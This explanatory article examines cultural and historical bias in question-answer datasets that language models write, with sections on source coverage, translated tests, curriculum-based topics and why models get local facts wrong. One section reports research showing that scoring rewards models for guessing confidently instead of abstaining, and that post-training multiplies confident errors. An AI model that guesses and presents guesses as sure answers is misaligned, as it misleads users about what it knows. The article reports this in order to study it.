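# Cultural and historical bias in question-answer data written by language models, and what manual curation can correct

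## What synthetic question-answer data is, and what counts as bias in it

A question-answer pair consists of a question and a reference answer, the answer that the dataset's makers treat as correct. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on large collections of these pairs, and researchers use other collections to test what the models know. People once wrote most of this material, but according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), text from models now plays a more central role. Synthetic question-answer data consists of pairs written by a language model, which is called the generator.

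A question-answer pair can be very simple. *BharatSynthQA* (Naik, Sharma and Agarwal, 2026) presents a dataset about Indian temples. One example starts from a Wikipedia passage on Kottekkad Temple, a Hindu temple about 8 km from Thrissur in Kerala. The generator produced a yes-or-no question about whether the temple is Buddhist (no), a short-answer question about which state it is in (Kerala), and a request to describe it, for which the reference answer repeats the passage almost word for word.

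*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) divides the uses of such data into training and evaluation. In training, developers adjust a model so that its replies come closer to the reference answers. In evaluation, the model receives only the question, and a person, a program or a second model compares its reply with the reference answer. One dataset can serve both purposes. Naik and colleagues, for example, set aside 69,074 pairs for training, 9,868 for checks during training and 19,735 for testing. If a reference answer is wrong, a model trained on it learns the error, and a model tested against it has a correct reply scored as wrong.

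Testers can also show the model the passage behind the question or withhold it. Without the passage, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, which researchers call closed-book answering. Naik and colleagues tested five recent models on short factual questions about temples. On a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.18 and 0.30 without the passage and between 0.73 and 0.77 with it.

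### Why models write the pairs

The most obvious reason to use synthetic data is cost. In *Task-Aware LLM Routing with Multi-Level Task-Profile-Guided Data Synthesis for Cold-Start Scenarios* (2026), generating 17,880 pairs cost about $14.34, against an estimate of roughly $6,000 for writing them by hand. That estimate assumes writers earn $30 for an eight-hour day, so the gap would be several times larger at rich-country wages. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) studied a related type of training data, records of which of two replies is better. They put the cost at about $1.30 for a human example and one to two cents for a synthetic one. However, the models they trained on synthetic data gained little after the first few hundred dollars, whereas human data kept helping at much larger budgets. On one of two tasks, human data eventually overtook synthetic data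 for two of three models.

Language models can also write far more question-answer items than human writers could. *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) used one model to produce 1,220,757 items in 306 languages. In 101 of those languages, it stopped only because the Wikipedia articles ran out.

For small languages, the alternative to synthetic data may be no dataset at all. Simonsen, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025) used a language model to write the Faroese questions in *FoQA*, partly because few native speakers are available to write and check them. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) report that developers of Icelandic tests often generate them or translate English ones because human work is slow and expensive. Their audit found flaws in the resulting tests, and several of its examples appear below.

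### From source text to released dataset

The Faroese project shows the usual order of work. Simonsen and colleagues chose Faroese Wikipedia articles of more than 1,000 characters. They gave these one by one to a generator, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, with a prompt that asked for two to ten questions whose answers appear word for word in the article. The same model then rephrased each question so that nobody could find the answer just by matching words. A program discarded output in the wrong format, leaving 10,001 draft pairs. A native speaker sorted 4,130 of them into correct and incorrect and repaired some of the questions. The team released 2,000 approved pairs and, in a separate file, the rejected ones.

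Manual curation is review in which people accept, correct or discard each pair. Projects differ greatly in how much of it they do. Naik and colleagues had three people rate a sample of 200 pairs and used a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output, for the other decisions. Smart asked volunteers how natural the questions sounded and told them to ignore whether a question was answerable. In *WikiQA-IS*, Arnardóttir, Einarsson and colleagues (2025) had one person review part of a dataset on Icelandic culture and history.

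These projects all began with a source passage, the text the generator is meant to draw on. A passage makes checking fairly easy, because a reviewer can compare the question-answer pair with it. A generator can also write from memory, given only a topic or an instruction, and then the reviewer has to find the evidence. Some datasets mix the two methods. To build *CultureSynth*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to play a local expert and propose topics, which gave more than a thousand keywords per language on average. Their system then looked up Wikipedia pages for the keywords and wrote pairs from the facts on those pages. The facts in such a dataset have a source, but a model chose the specific topics from memory.

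Translation is the remaining route, and it is now used on a large scale. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, describes a training collection of about 2.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 22 Indian languages, all translated from English. About two-fifths of the planned mix was question-answer material that a model had generated from web pages. The paper warns that a translated test question can keep the assumptions of the place it came from.

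A widely used science test for American schoolchildren, which has been translated into Icelandic, includes a question about the causes of low rainfall in Nevada. Ingimundarson and colleagues point out that it is unclear why an Icelandic test should contain this question. Adapting the material can make it worse. In one version, the translating model replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones, so Louis Pasteur became "Louis Guðmundsson" and a question about his treatment of milk lost its connection to the real scientist.

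### Bias and other faults

Cultural bias is a dataset's systematic tendency to treat the subjects, assumptions or judgments of some cultures as the norm, and to leave out or misdescribe those of others. Research on language models mostly concerns bias toward Western cultures. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) describes models as tending to fall back on Western values, norms and practices, even when the prompt specifies a non-Western setting. But bias can also favor one culture within a country, as it would in a dataset on India that presented northern customs as Indian customs in general.

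Historical bias is a similar tilt in accounts of the past. It affects which periods, peoples and interpretations a dataset covers, and how it presents them. In the literature on fairness in machine learning, the phrase has another meaning that doesn't concern slanted accounts of history. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use it for data that describe the world accurately but reflect conditions people may not want a system to reproduce. Their example is an image search for "CEO" in a year when women ran 5% of the largest American companies.

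Both definitions depend on the word "systematic". One wrong date is a mistake, and it becomes evidence of bias only if the mistakes lean in some direction, for instance if a generator gets dates right for European kings and wrong for African ones. It helps to keep the more ordinary faults apart from bias, since they call for different checks:

- A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. *MultiWikiQA* contains a pair, drawn from an article about the Icelandic philosopher Salvör Nordal, that asks which couple had a son named Sigurjón Nordal. Ingimundarson and colleagues found that no such name appears in the article. The stored answer names Salvör's parents.
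- An unsupported claim is a statement that the source passage or cited evidence does not back, whether or not it is true. Naik and colleagues therefore had their model judge score correctness and faithfulness to the passage separately.
- A language error breaks the rules of the language or misuses a word. The Faroese generator gave nouns the wrong gender, slipped in Icelandic words and used a term meaning "main city" where Faroese has its own word for a capital.

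In their audit, Ingimundarson and colleagues put wrong answers and very poor translations under a single label. They acknowledge that this is a drawback, because a wrong answer will distort a test score, while a model may answer correctly despite a poor translation.

### One festival, five faults

To illustrate the differences, suppose that the river town of Kelvara celebrates Lamp Night every October. A short encyclopedia passage says that the festival commemorates the flood of 1783, when ferrymen carried the townspeople to safety by lamplight. A sound pair would ask "What does Lamp Night in Kelvara commemorate?" and answer "The flood of 1783, when ferrymen carried the townspeople to safety." The table shows five altered versions of this pair.

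| Fault | What the dataset contains | What a reviewer needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | "The flood of 1738." | The passage |
| True but unsupported detail | "The flood of 1783, which also swept away the town mill." | The passage, which has no mill in it |
| Foreign default | "Lamp Night is Kelvara's version of Halloween." | Some idea of what the festival means to the people who keep it |
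| Loaded wording | "The flood of 1783, which the townspeople still mark with a quaint traditional rite." | A sense of how those words sound in Kelvara |
| Question nobody thought to ask | No pair about who the ferrymen were | The whole set, and knowledge of the town's past |

Suppose the flood did destroy the mill. A reviewer who checks answers against the town archive will keep that detail, while one who checks them against the passage will cut it. Both are being careful, but they are applying different standards, so a project has to decide which to use before the review starts.

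### Thin and thick errors

These errors also differ in how they can be checked. A thin error, such as the wrong date, is a cultural or linguistic mistake that a reviewer can check against a fact or a rule. A thick error, such as the Halloween comparison or the quaint rite, is a mistake of connotation, fit or missing context, which a local reader notices even though each stated fact may be true.

The terms "thin description" and "thick description" come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains what the wink signalled. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz applied the distinction to the study of cultures. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) applied it to AI through workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, who judged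 computer-generated images of their own cultures. The participants considered much more than accuracy, and their standards drew on their own social experience and on discussion with one another.

*JuICE* (2026) applied the idea to text. In it, 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in stories, suggestions and advice from language models. In one thick error, a story set in Bangladesh places a character in a coffee shop, where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Bangladesh has coffee shops, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. In another, a story set in Indonesia uses the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. A reply that credited an Indonesian university with a degree programme it does not offer contained a thin error, which a reader could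 confirm by checking the university's list of courses.

Thick errors are harder to agree on, and *JuICE* kept an error only if every human validator accepted it. The texts in that study were also much longer than most reference answers. A one-word answer, such as "Kerala", is unlikely to have an unfortunate connotation, so in short pairs a thick error is more likely to be in the question, in its assumptions or its descriptions of people. Explanatory answers are more likely than one-word answers to contain thick errors.

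Missing context is one of the thick categories in *JuICE*. In one example, a reply listed Indonesia's minority religions but left out Catholicism and Confucianism, both of which the state recognizes. A knowledgeable reader can catch that omission from the list alone.

### Faults that no single pair contains

A reviewer cannot find Kelvara's missing question by reading the dataset. Suppose the ferrymen belonged to a minority whom the town expelled ten years after the flood, and older residents regard the expulsion as the most important part of the story. The dataset has 200 pairs about the lamps, the food, the date and the route of the procession. Every answer is correct, respectfully worded and fully supported by the passage. A reviewer who reads the pairs one at a time will rightly approve all 200, though none mentions the expulsion. Correcting the existing answers would not add it. Somebody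 has to write a new pair, and must first learn from a source other than the dataset that one is missing.

Suresh and Guttag call this type of fault representation bias, meaning that some part of the relevant population is underrepresented in the data. They cite ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, of which about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. The problem lies in these proportions rather than in any single photograph, and it showed up as weaker recognition of bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan and India.

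The same holds for questions. *Global MMLU* (2024) found that 28% of the questions in MMLU, a 57-subject English test that developers have translated into many languages, require knowledge tied to a particular culture, region or dialect. Of those, 86.5% concern Western culture, or about a quarter of the whole test. A question about American law may still be a fair test of that subject.

Loaded wording can be a fault in a single question-answer pair or across a whole dataset. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* summarizes earlier work which found that models attach the word "traditional" to non-Western cultures far more often than to Western ones. A reviewer can remove the word where it sounds condescending, but will leave it in most pairs because it is accurate and harmless there. The imbalance is therefore visible only when someone counts the word across the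 whole dataset.

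## How the choice of texts and questions decides whose culture is covered

The generator wrote no question about Kelvara's ferrymen because the encyclopedia passage did not say who they were. Subjects can be left out in this way before there are any answers to check. A subject is covered only if someone has written about it, the dataset's makers collect that text, the prompt allows the subject, and the generator writes a question about it rather than about something else.

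### Which texts exist and which get collected

The amount of text available varies greatly between languages. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) list the number of speakers of 24 languages beside each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that they treat as a rough guide to what models learn from. English makes up 45% of a 2025 snapshot. Hindi, with 609 million speakers, makes up 0.19%, hardly more than the share for Catalan, which has 9 million speakers. Basque has fewer than a million speakers but about eleven times as much text as Hausa, which has 94 million. These figures are for text written in each language, and plenty of English pages describe Hausa life. But a generator that works from Hausa-language sources has very little text to use.

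Wikipedia is a common source for question-answer data. Ingimundarson and colleagues note that all three Icelandic question-answering tests they examined draw on it, so a subject that Icelandic Wikipedia lacks is likely to be missing from all three.

Rules for selecting articles narrow the range of texts further. The Faroese project's minimum article length is sensible when each article has to yield several questions, but in a small edition it probably excludes the articles about villages, minor poets and local customs. Even projects that aim for balance can end up with uneven amounts of data across languages. Zhang and colleagues obtained 4,172 pairs in Chinese and 3,346 in Korean but only 1,416 in Arabic, which has about four times as many speakers as Korean. They attribute the imbalance to the uneven distribution of the keywords their system starts from.

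Each type of source also leaves something out. Wikipedia editors are expected to cite published sources, so a story that Kelvara's families have only told aloud cannot be included until someone publishes it. News and web forums cover recent matters, many of them trivial. One dataset of forum questions includes one about which of two Korean high schools is harder to get into. School curricula contain what a government wants pupils to know, and governments revise them slowly. Dataset makers tend to leave out specialist scholarship because they usually want questions that ordinary people would recognize.

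### Machine-written articles in small Wikipedias

In some small Wikipedia editions, much of the source text now comes from machine translation. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, reports that volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated portions. The article also reports that when Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition, he began by deleting almost everything in it.

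These estimates measure how much of the text is machine translation, and some of that text may be accurate. But even an accurate translation carries over the subjects that editors of the larger edition chose, and a bad one also adds errors. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes well-meaning people who publish material in small languages without the expertise to check it. The material stays online and becomes training data. Question-answer generation passes the errors on, because a reviewer who compares a pair with the faulty article it came from finds that they match.

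Wikipedia's editors have restricted a number of paid translators after finding that their AI translations contained invented material, according to a 404 Media report quoted in Holwerda's *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (2026). The English edition now bans AI-generated articles, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). But each edition sets its own rules, and the English ban does little for an edition with only a handful of volunteers.

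### Which country a model chooses when the question names none

A generator with good sources can still favor some places over others. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested for this by asking models about culture without naming a place. They wrote 1,320 questions with the help of GPT-5.1, twenty on each of 66 subjects, and removed accidental mentions of places by hand. One question was what values shape family life "in region/place", and the team instructed the models to answer briefly and choose the place themselves. The team translated the questions into 24 languages and collected about 253,000 responses from eight models.

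A model judge, GPT-4o mini, then listed up to five countries or regions for each response. The researchers checked 264 of its decisions by hand and found 98% of them correct, though the check covered only English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque.

About two-thirds of the responses concerned a country where the language of the prompt is official. The share ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command-R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Outside those home countries, the models named Japan 13,261 times, the United States 9,518 times, India 3,940 times and China 3,908 times. Egypt, the only African country among the twelve the researchers tabulated, came up 1,280 times. The United States total excludes 2,028 mentions in English, but it would still be lower than Japan's if they were included.

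This result only partly fits the usual complaint about Western bias, because Japan was the most frequent foreign country for five of the eight models. The United States was the most frequent for two, and the two countries appeared equally often for one. In history and politics, Japan fell to third or fourth place, and France was unusually prominent in history.

The language of the prompt made a large difference. Each row below covers 10,560 responses, and the last column gives the average number of different countries or regions that a model named.

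| Prompt language | Share of web text | Responses about a home country | No place identified | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the US | Different places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.8% | 31% | 2% | 2,893 | 2,028 | 157 |
| Russian | 6.1% | 36% | 2% | 1,423 | 657 | 146 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 66% | 1% | 843 | 588 | 136 |
| Hindi | 0.19% | 70% | 16% | 94 | 104 | 56 |
| Swahili | 0.010% | 78% | 1% | 230 | 389 | 89 |
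| Hausa | 0.0027% | 51% | 31% | 30 | 99 | 49 |
| Assamese | 0.0025% | 83% | 1% | 41 | 53 | 41 |

Across all 24 languages, models named a wider range of places in the languages with more web text (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean the same order). Answering an Assamese question with an example from India isn't obviously a fault, but the choice of language strongly affects whose culture a dataset covers. A team that generates open cultural questions in English and then translates them into Hausa may get many examples from Japan. Working in Hausa from the start will produce more local material, but may also produce many unusable responses.

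The researchers also looked for the training stage where the tilt appears. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then turn it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example prompts and good replies. Across eight pairs of base and finished models tested in English, mentions of Japan rose from an average of 148 per 1,320 questions in the base models to 341 in the finished ones, while mentions of India fell from 146 to 92. Mentions of the United States rose less, from 299 to 343.

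OLMo is a family of open models whose developers publish the intermediate versions, which allowed a closer look. In OLMo-3-7B, mentions of Japan rose from 35 in the base model to 395 after supervised fine-tuning and 478 in the finished model. Part of that rise occurred because the base model gave no usable place for 608 of the questions. Among usable responses, mentions of Japan still rose from about 5 to 32 per hundred. In OLMo-2-7B, the United States gained the most, rising from 97 mentions to 520 after supervised fine-tuning.

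Supervised fine-tuning uses question-answer pairs, often synthetic ones, so these results suggest that skewed pairs can produce models with skewed preferences, and those models may then write the next set of pairs. The evidence for this loop is indirect, because Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not examine the fine-tuning data and recorded which places models chose in answers, not in questions they wrote. Base models also needed a different prompt, with worked examples, but the preference for Japan and the United States largely remained when the team gave that prompt to finished OLMo models. All the models in the study are small or older by the standards of late 2026, and newer models may favor other countries.

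### Subjects that arrive with a translation

Translating questions that people have already written avoids a generator's preferences but keeps the original writers' choice of subjects. The Icelandic question about rainfall in Nevada covers a reasonable subject for American pupils, and even a perfect translation would not have changed that subject. Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt that such a test is relevant for Icelandic, whether a person or a machine translates it, and suggest using material from Iceland's own schools instead.

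Changing the place name does not always help either. For BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge in 16 countries, native speakers wrote questions, which were then translated and reused with other countries' names. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* that one resulting question asks for the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving.

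### Masterpieces and tourist clichés

Branco and colleagues object more broadly to how researchers test cultural knowledge. Some test sets, they argue, ask for generalizations, such as how people in Greece celebrate New Year's Day. People disagree about the answers, which tend toward what an outsider would find picturesque. Other sets collect encyclopedia facts about novelists, Nobel laureates and works of art. Those facts may be correct without being what people in the country think of as their culture. They are also all over the web, so nearly any model can learn them, and testing for them does little to show which models know a place well.

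The group also objects to using one list of topics for every country, since this describes each culture from the same external viewpoint. It includes CultureSynth, the dataset by Zhang and colleagues, in this criticism, and adds that the best model already scores over 75% there with the others close behind. But the group misreads the scores. Zhang and colleagues reported net win rates, the percentage of comparisons a model wins against a fixed rival minus the percentage it loses. The best model scored 76, the second 36 and the weakest about −96, so CultureSynth separates models quite well, even if the objection to its topics is right.

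Branco and colleagues hired nine undergraduates to write questions about Portuguese culture and deliberately didn't define the term for them. Each question needed a single factual answer that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should know. Questions could not mention Portugal and were supposed to avoid proper names. One approved example asks for the capital of stone soup, meaning the town known for that dish. A second team removed duplicates and checked the rest, which left 327 questions.

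Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36% of the new set's questions correctly, and 78% when it was told to assume a Portuguese context. On a Portuguese version of BLEnD, whose questions tend to reveal which country they are about, it scored 55% with or without that instruction. A version of Llama 70B that developers had adapted to Portuguese beat the original by 14 points on the new set, but by less than 2 on the BLEnD version.

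With the instruction, however, the adapted model scored slightly lower than the original on the new set, 61% against 63%. Adaptation seems to have taught it to default to Portugal more than it taught it new facts about Portugal. That default is useful to measure, since Portuguese users don't add "in Portugal" to every question. But a low score on this test may mean only that the model answered as if the question were about Brazil.

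The rules for the students' questions favor what everyone learns, so they exclude specialist knowledge and probably much of what only a minority community would know. They also exclude recent culture by requiring information at least three years old. The students were asked to prefer questions that chatbots get wrong, which partly explains the low scores.

### Topic lists from library catalogs

CultureSynth fixes its topics before searching for texts. Zhang and colleagues merged five library classification systems, including Dewey, Library of Congress and national systems from China and Japan, into 12 main topics and 130 subtopics. GPT-4 expanded these into more than 300 narrower topics for each language. The system then searched both the English and local-language editions of Wikipedia, discarded pages without relevant cultural content, and took up to three facts from each remaining page.

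The list guarantees some breadth because it required the generator to cover law, medicine and education too. Without it, a generator asked for questions about Korean culture might keep returning to food and festivals. The released test contains roughly equal numbers of questions for each language and main topic.

But library catalogs classify some regions and languages in more detail than others. Under political science, the list has headings for North America, the United States, Canada and Latin America, Europe and Asia, but none for Africa. Under literature, it names Latin, classical Greek, Vietnamese and Thai, while Hindi, Bengali and Swahili fall under "other specific languages". Sampling equally from each main topic does not correct this imbalance, because it lies in the subheadings.

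CultureSynth's prompts instruct the model to skip historical points when it extracts facts, and history is not one of the 12 main topics. A user who takes CultureSynth as a general test of cultural knowledge could easily miss this gap. The prompts also ask for whatever makes a country different from others, which favors the distinctive over the ordinary. If a page offers no foreign comparison, the prompts explicitly make the United States the default, and the model has to explain from its own knowledge how it differs.

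Native speakers checked 120 question-answer pairs in each of the seven languages. They rated almost 99% of the answers as good, but judged only 84% of the questions culturally relevant, with a low of 67% in Korean. They assessed clarity and safety, relevance, and agreement with Wikipedia, and none of these criteria would have led them to report a missing subject.

### Topics from a national curriculum

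Yoo, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness*, take their topics from a national school curriculum. Their system, CuCu, starts with South Korea's 2022 social studies curriculum, which they divided into 357 learning outcomes, keeping 158. For each one, a model writes a question, a second model checks whether it covers the outcome, and the system revises it up to five times. A filter removes questions unrelated to culture.

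The system then rewords each question twice and makes three Korean versions of every wording: one without a country, one that refers to "our" society and one that names South Korea. One author, who went through Korean schools, edited the questions and removed topics that were too generic or too specialized. The team translated the versions that name South Korea into English, Chinese and Japanese, for a total of 2,844 questions. Four models answered each question at three levels of difficulty, which produced the 34,128 question-answer pairs in the dataset, called KCaQA.

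Korean experts chose the learning outcomes in the curriculum, which is an advantage over a library catalog. The outcomes cover Korean history, geography, politics and economics, and reflect what Korean society expects people to know. However, they describe what pupils should study without supplying the facts. For example, one outcome is for pupils to explore how recent social changes have affected daily life. The curriculum therefore determines the questions much more than the answers, which come largely from what the models already know.

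Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that a curriculum contains official knowledge rather than the full range of a culture, and may carry over a government's bias or revisionism. This problem is separate from how the models word answers about disputed events. The curriculum they used covers only South Korea and omits North Korean language and schooling. The approach also suits a country whose borders roughly match a single culture, and would work less well in one with many regions and several curricula.

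Three of the authors also judged how easily the material would transfer to other countries. Of the 158 learning outcomes, 118 needed only a culturally careful translation, 35 needed different names or expressions, and 5, all related to North Korea, could not transfer. Yoo and colleagues take this as a sign that the method will scale. The counts also suggest that about three-quarters of the outcomes are general social studies topics, such as falling birth rates, with a Korean setting added. These outcomes resemble the interchangeable questions that Branco and colleagues criticize in BLEnD, though the answers here are at least meant to be about Korea.

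The human check has a related limit. A reviewer who was taught the curriculum at school can recognize a question that misrepresents it, but if Kelvara's schools never taught the expulsion of the ferrymen, that reviewer might not notice that the questions omit it.

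## Why leading models give wrong answers about local facts

When models answer from memory, as they mostly did for KCaQA, the quality of their answers depends on how much they retain about the place. Even the strongest models retain little about subjects that few people write about.

### How a local fact gets lost

A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, runs the model on an enormous number of documents and adjusts its internal values to make the word that actually comes next more probable. If thousands of documents give the date of the French Revolution, thousands of adjustments make the model more likely to produce that date. Two documents giving the date of Kelvara's flood have only a slight effect, which adjustments from text about floods in other towns may outweigh.

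Grammar and style recur in every document, so the model learns them thoroughly. When asked about the flood, it will still write a well-formed sentence with a year in it, but the year is whatever its training makes most probable and may come from a better-known case. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MSQA* that the largest group of errors on local questions involved a wrong custom, belief or symbol. They report that the model often had the right region or topic but gave a name that is more familiar worldwide, though they did not count how often the substitute was the more famous one.

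A model's answer can also depend on the language of the question. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the capital of Irion County, Texas. It correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali, both real American place names. The model had evidently stored the fact but did not retrieve it when asked in Hindi or Bengali.

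### Facts that appear only once

The best-known theoretical account, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), argues that pretraining would lead models to make false statements even if every training document were true.

Their proof starts with a sorting task. Half of a pile of statements are true ones from the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement: those above a certain cutoff count as valid and the rest as errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a lower bound:

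error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

For birthdays, the second term is small because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text, and pretraining pushes δ toward zero. So a model will generate false statements on subjects where it cannot distinguish them from true ones.

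Birthdays lack the patterns that make the sorting easy for spelling. For arbitrary facts like these, the paper derives a simpler rule, extending Kalai and Vempala's earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The error rate after pretraining should be at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts some correction terms, which, leaving δ aside, come to about one percentage point for a billion training examples and 12 points for a million.

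The proof of this rule uses the facts that appear only once in a collection of text to estimate how much is missing from it altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a one-in-five chance of belonging to a species they haven't seen before. Likewise, a collection of text with many one-off facts probably lacks many others. The rule does not mean that models forget whatever they have seen only once.

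*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work in *Nature*, names obituaries and town meeting notes as likely sources of one-off facts. The paper does not discuss culture, but much local history survives in similar documents. It also concedes that how often a fact is repeated does not fully explain models' errors. References to books and articles tend to appear in many places, yet models are notorious for inventing them, possibly because a neural network stores such details less reliably than a database.

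The first version of the theory also has a peculiar notion of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a fact as a statement contained in the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating if it mentioned the expulsion of Kelvara's ferrymen, which Wikipedia omits, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors and notes that real text would probably make the model's errors worse.

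### Why guessing pays

These bounds apply to models that have only been pretrained. A finished model could avoid false answers by replying "I don't know", so Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable. They blame its persistence partly on how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of getting a date right earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine score answers this way.

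They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for each error. A correct answer earns one point and an abstention zero. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, and the *Nature* version has the right figure.) If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is p − 3(1−p), or 4p − 3. That is 0.2 points at 80% confidence, zero at 75% and −0.2 at 70%, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above the threshold. At t = 0 there is no penalty, so the expected score is p, and any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining.

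The *Nature* paper reports an experiment in which four leading models of late 2025 answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model judged whether its two answers agreed and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors but also lost some correct answers, so accuracy fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A company that chose its methods by accuracy would therefore reject this procedure, even though it raised the average score when one point is deducted for each error, from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini and from 0.02 to 0.21 for Grok.

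The experiment shows that the incentive exists, though not how strongly developers respond to it. When told, in effect, that an error would lose them 3 or 9 points, the models abstained more often, but all four still answered so many questions that they would have scored higher by declining them all. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state how much an error would matter to them.

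In the theory, whether an answer is correct depends only on the question and the reply, not on what the asker had in mind. This poses a further difficulty for cultural questions, because a question that leaves out the country, like those Branco and colleagues collected in Portugal, may have several defensible answers.

### What later training does to confidence

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into an assistant. The study tested them on 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers to which a model assigned an average probability of at least 95% per word. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors. The post-trained models made between 560 and 2,061, 10 to 35 times as many, and their overall accuracy was 8 to 11 percentage points lower.

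Part of the increase came from the chat format, but even without it, three finished models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. These multipliers are rough because the base versions made few confident errors. The base version of Qwen3-8B, for example, made 50 in one test and 92 in another.

Confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages receive between 10 and 10,000 views a month, a range that probably includes many regional poets and village temples. When Mistral-7B confidently gave a wrong name, it ranked the correct one first in under 4% of cases and below fiftieth in more than a third.

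Huang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to preference training, in which a model learns to favor one reply over another. The usual method keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two, even if the model hasn't learned the fact in question. Limiting the gap reduced confident errors by 2% to 11% after one pass through the training data and by up to 35% after eight. This explanation is compatible with the one about test scores, since both involve rewards for sounding sure. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to the largest systems.

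Datta and colleagues found more encouraging results when they tested three ways of detecting false answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models' accuracy dropped sharply in the languages with less text, but the detectors' performance often dropped several times less. The best detectors used a model's internal activity, which apparently contains signs of uncertainty even when the answer sounds certain. However, the study's factual questions covered only capitals, countries and official languages. Detectors trained only on English also did poorly in other languages, so a project in Faroese would first need many Faroese answers that people had marked as right or wrong.

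### A test of local knowledge in eleven languages

MSQA, published in July 2026, tests what leading models know about particular places. Native speakers wrote its 1,064 short factual questions from local sources in English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Indonesian and Malay. Chen and colleagues put each question to 21 models five times, without giving them any passage or search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers, including its own, and agreed with human judges on 98% of a sample of 600.

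The table shows six of the models. All figures are percentages except the last column, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | F score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 29.6 | 2.6 | 68.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 43.2 | 1.7 | 55.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 34.1 | 17.8 | 52.8 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4 | 48.0 | 1.6 | 50.8 | 2.4 |
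| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 21.7 | 38.8 | 49.0 | 17.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 24.9 | 65.3 | 9.8 | 26.2 | −40.4 |

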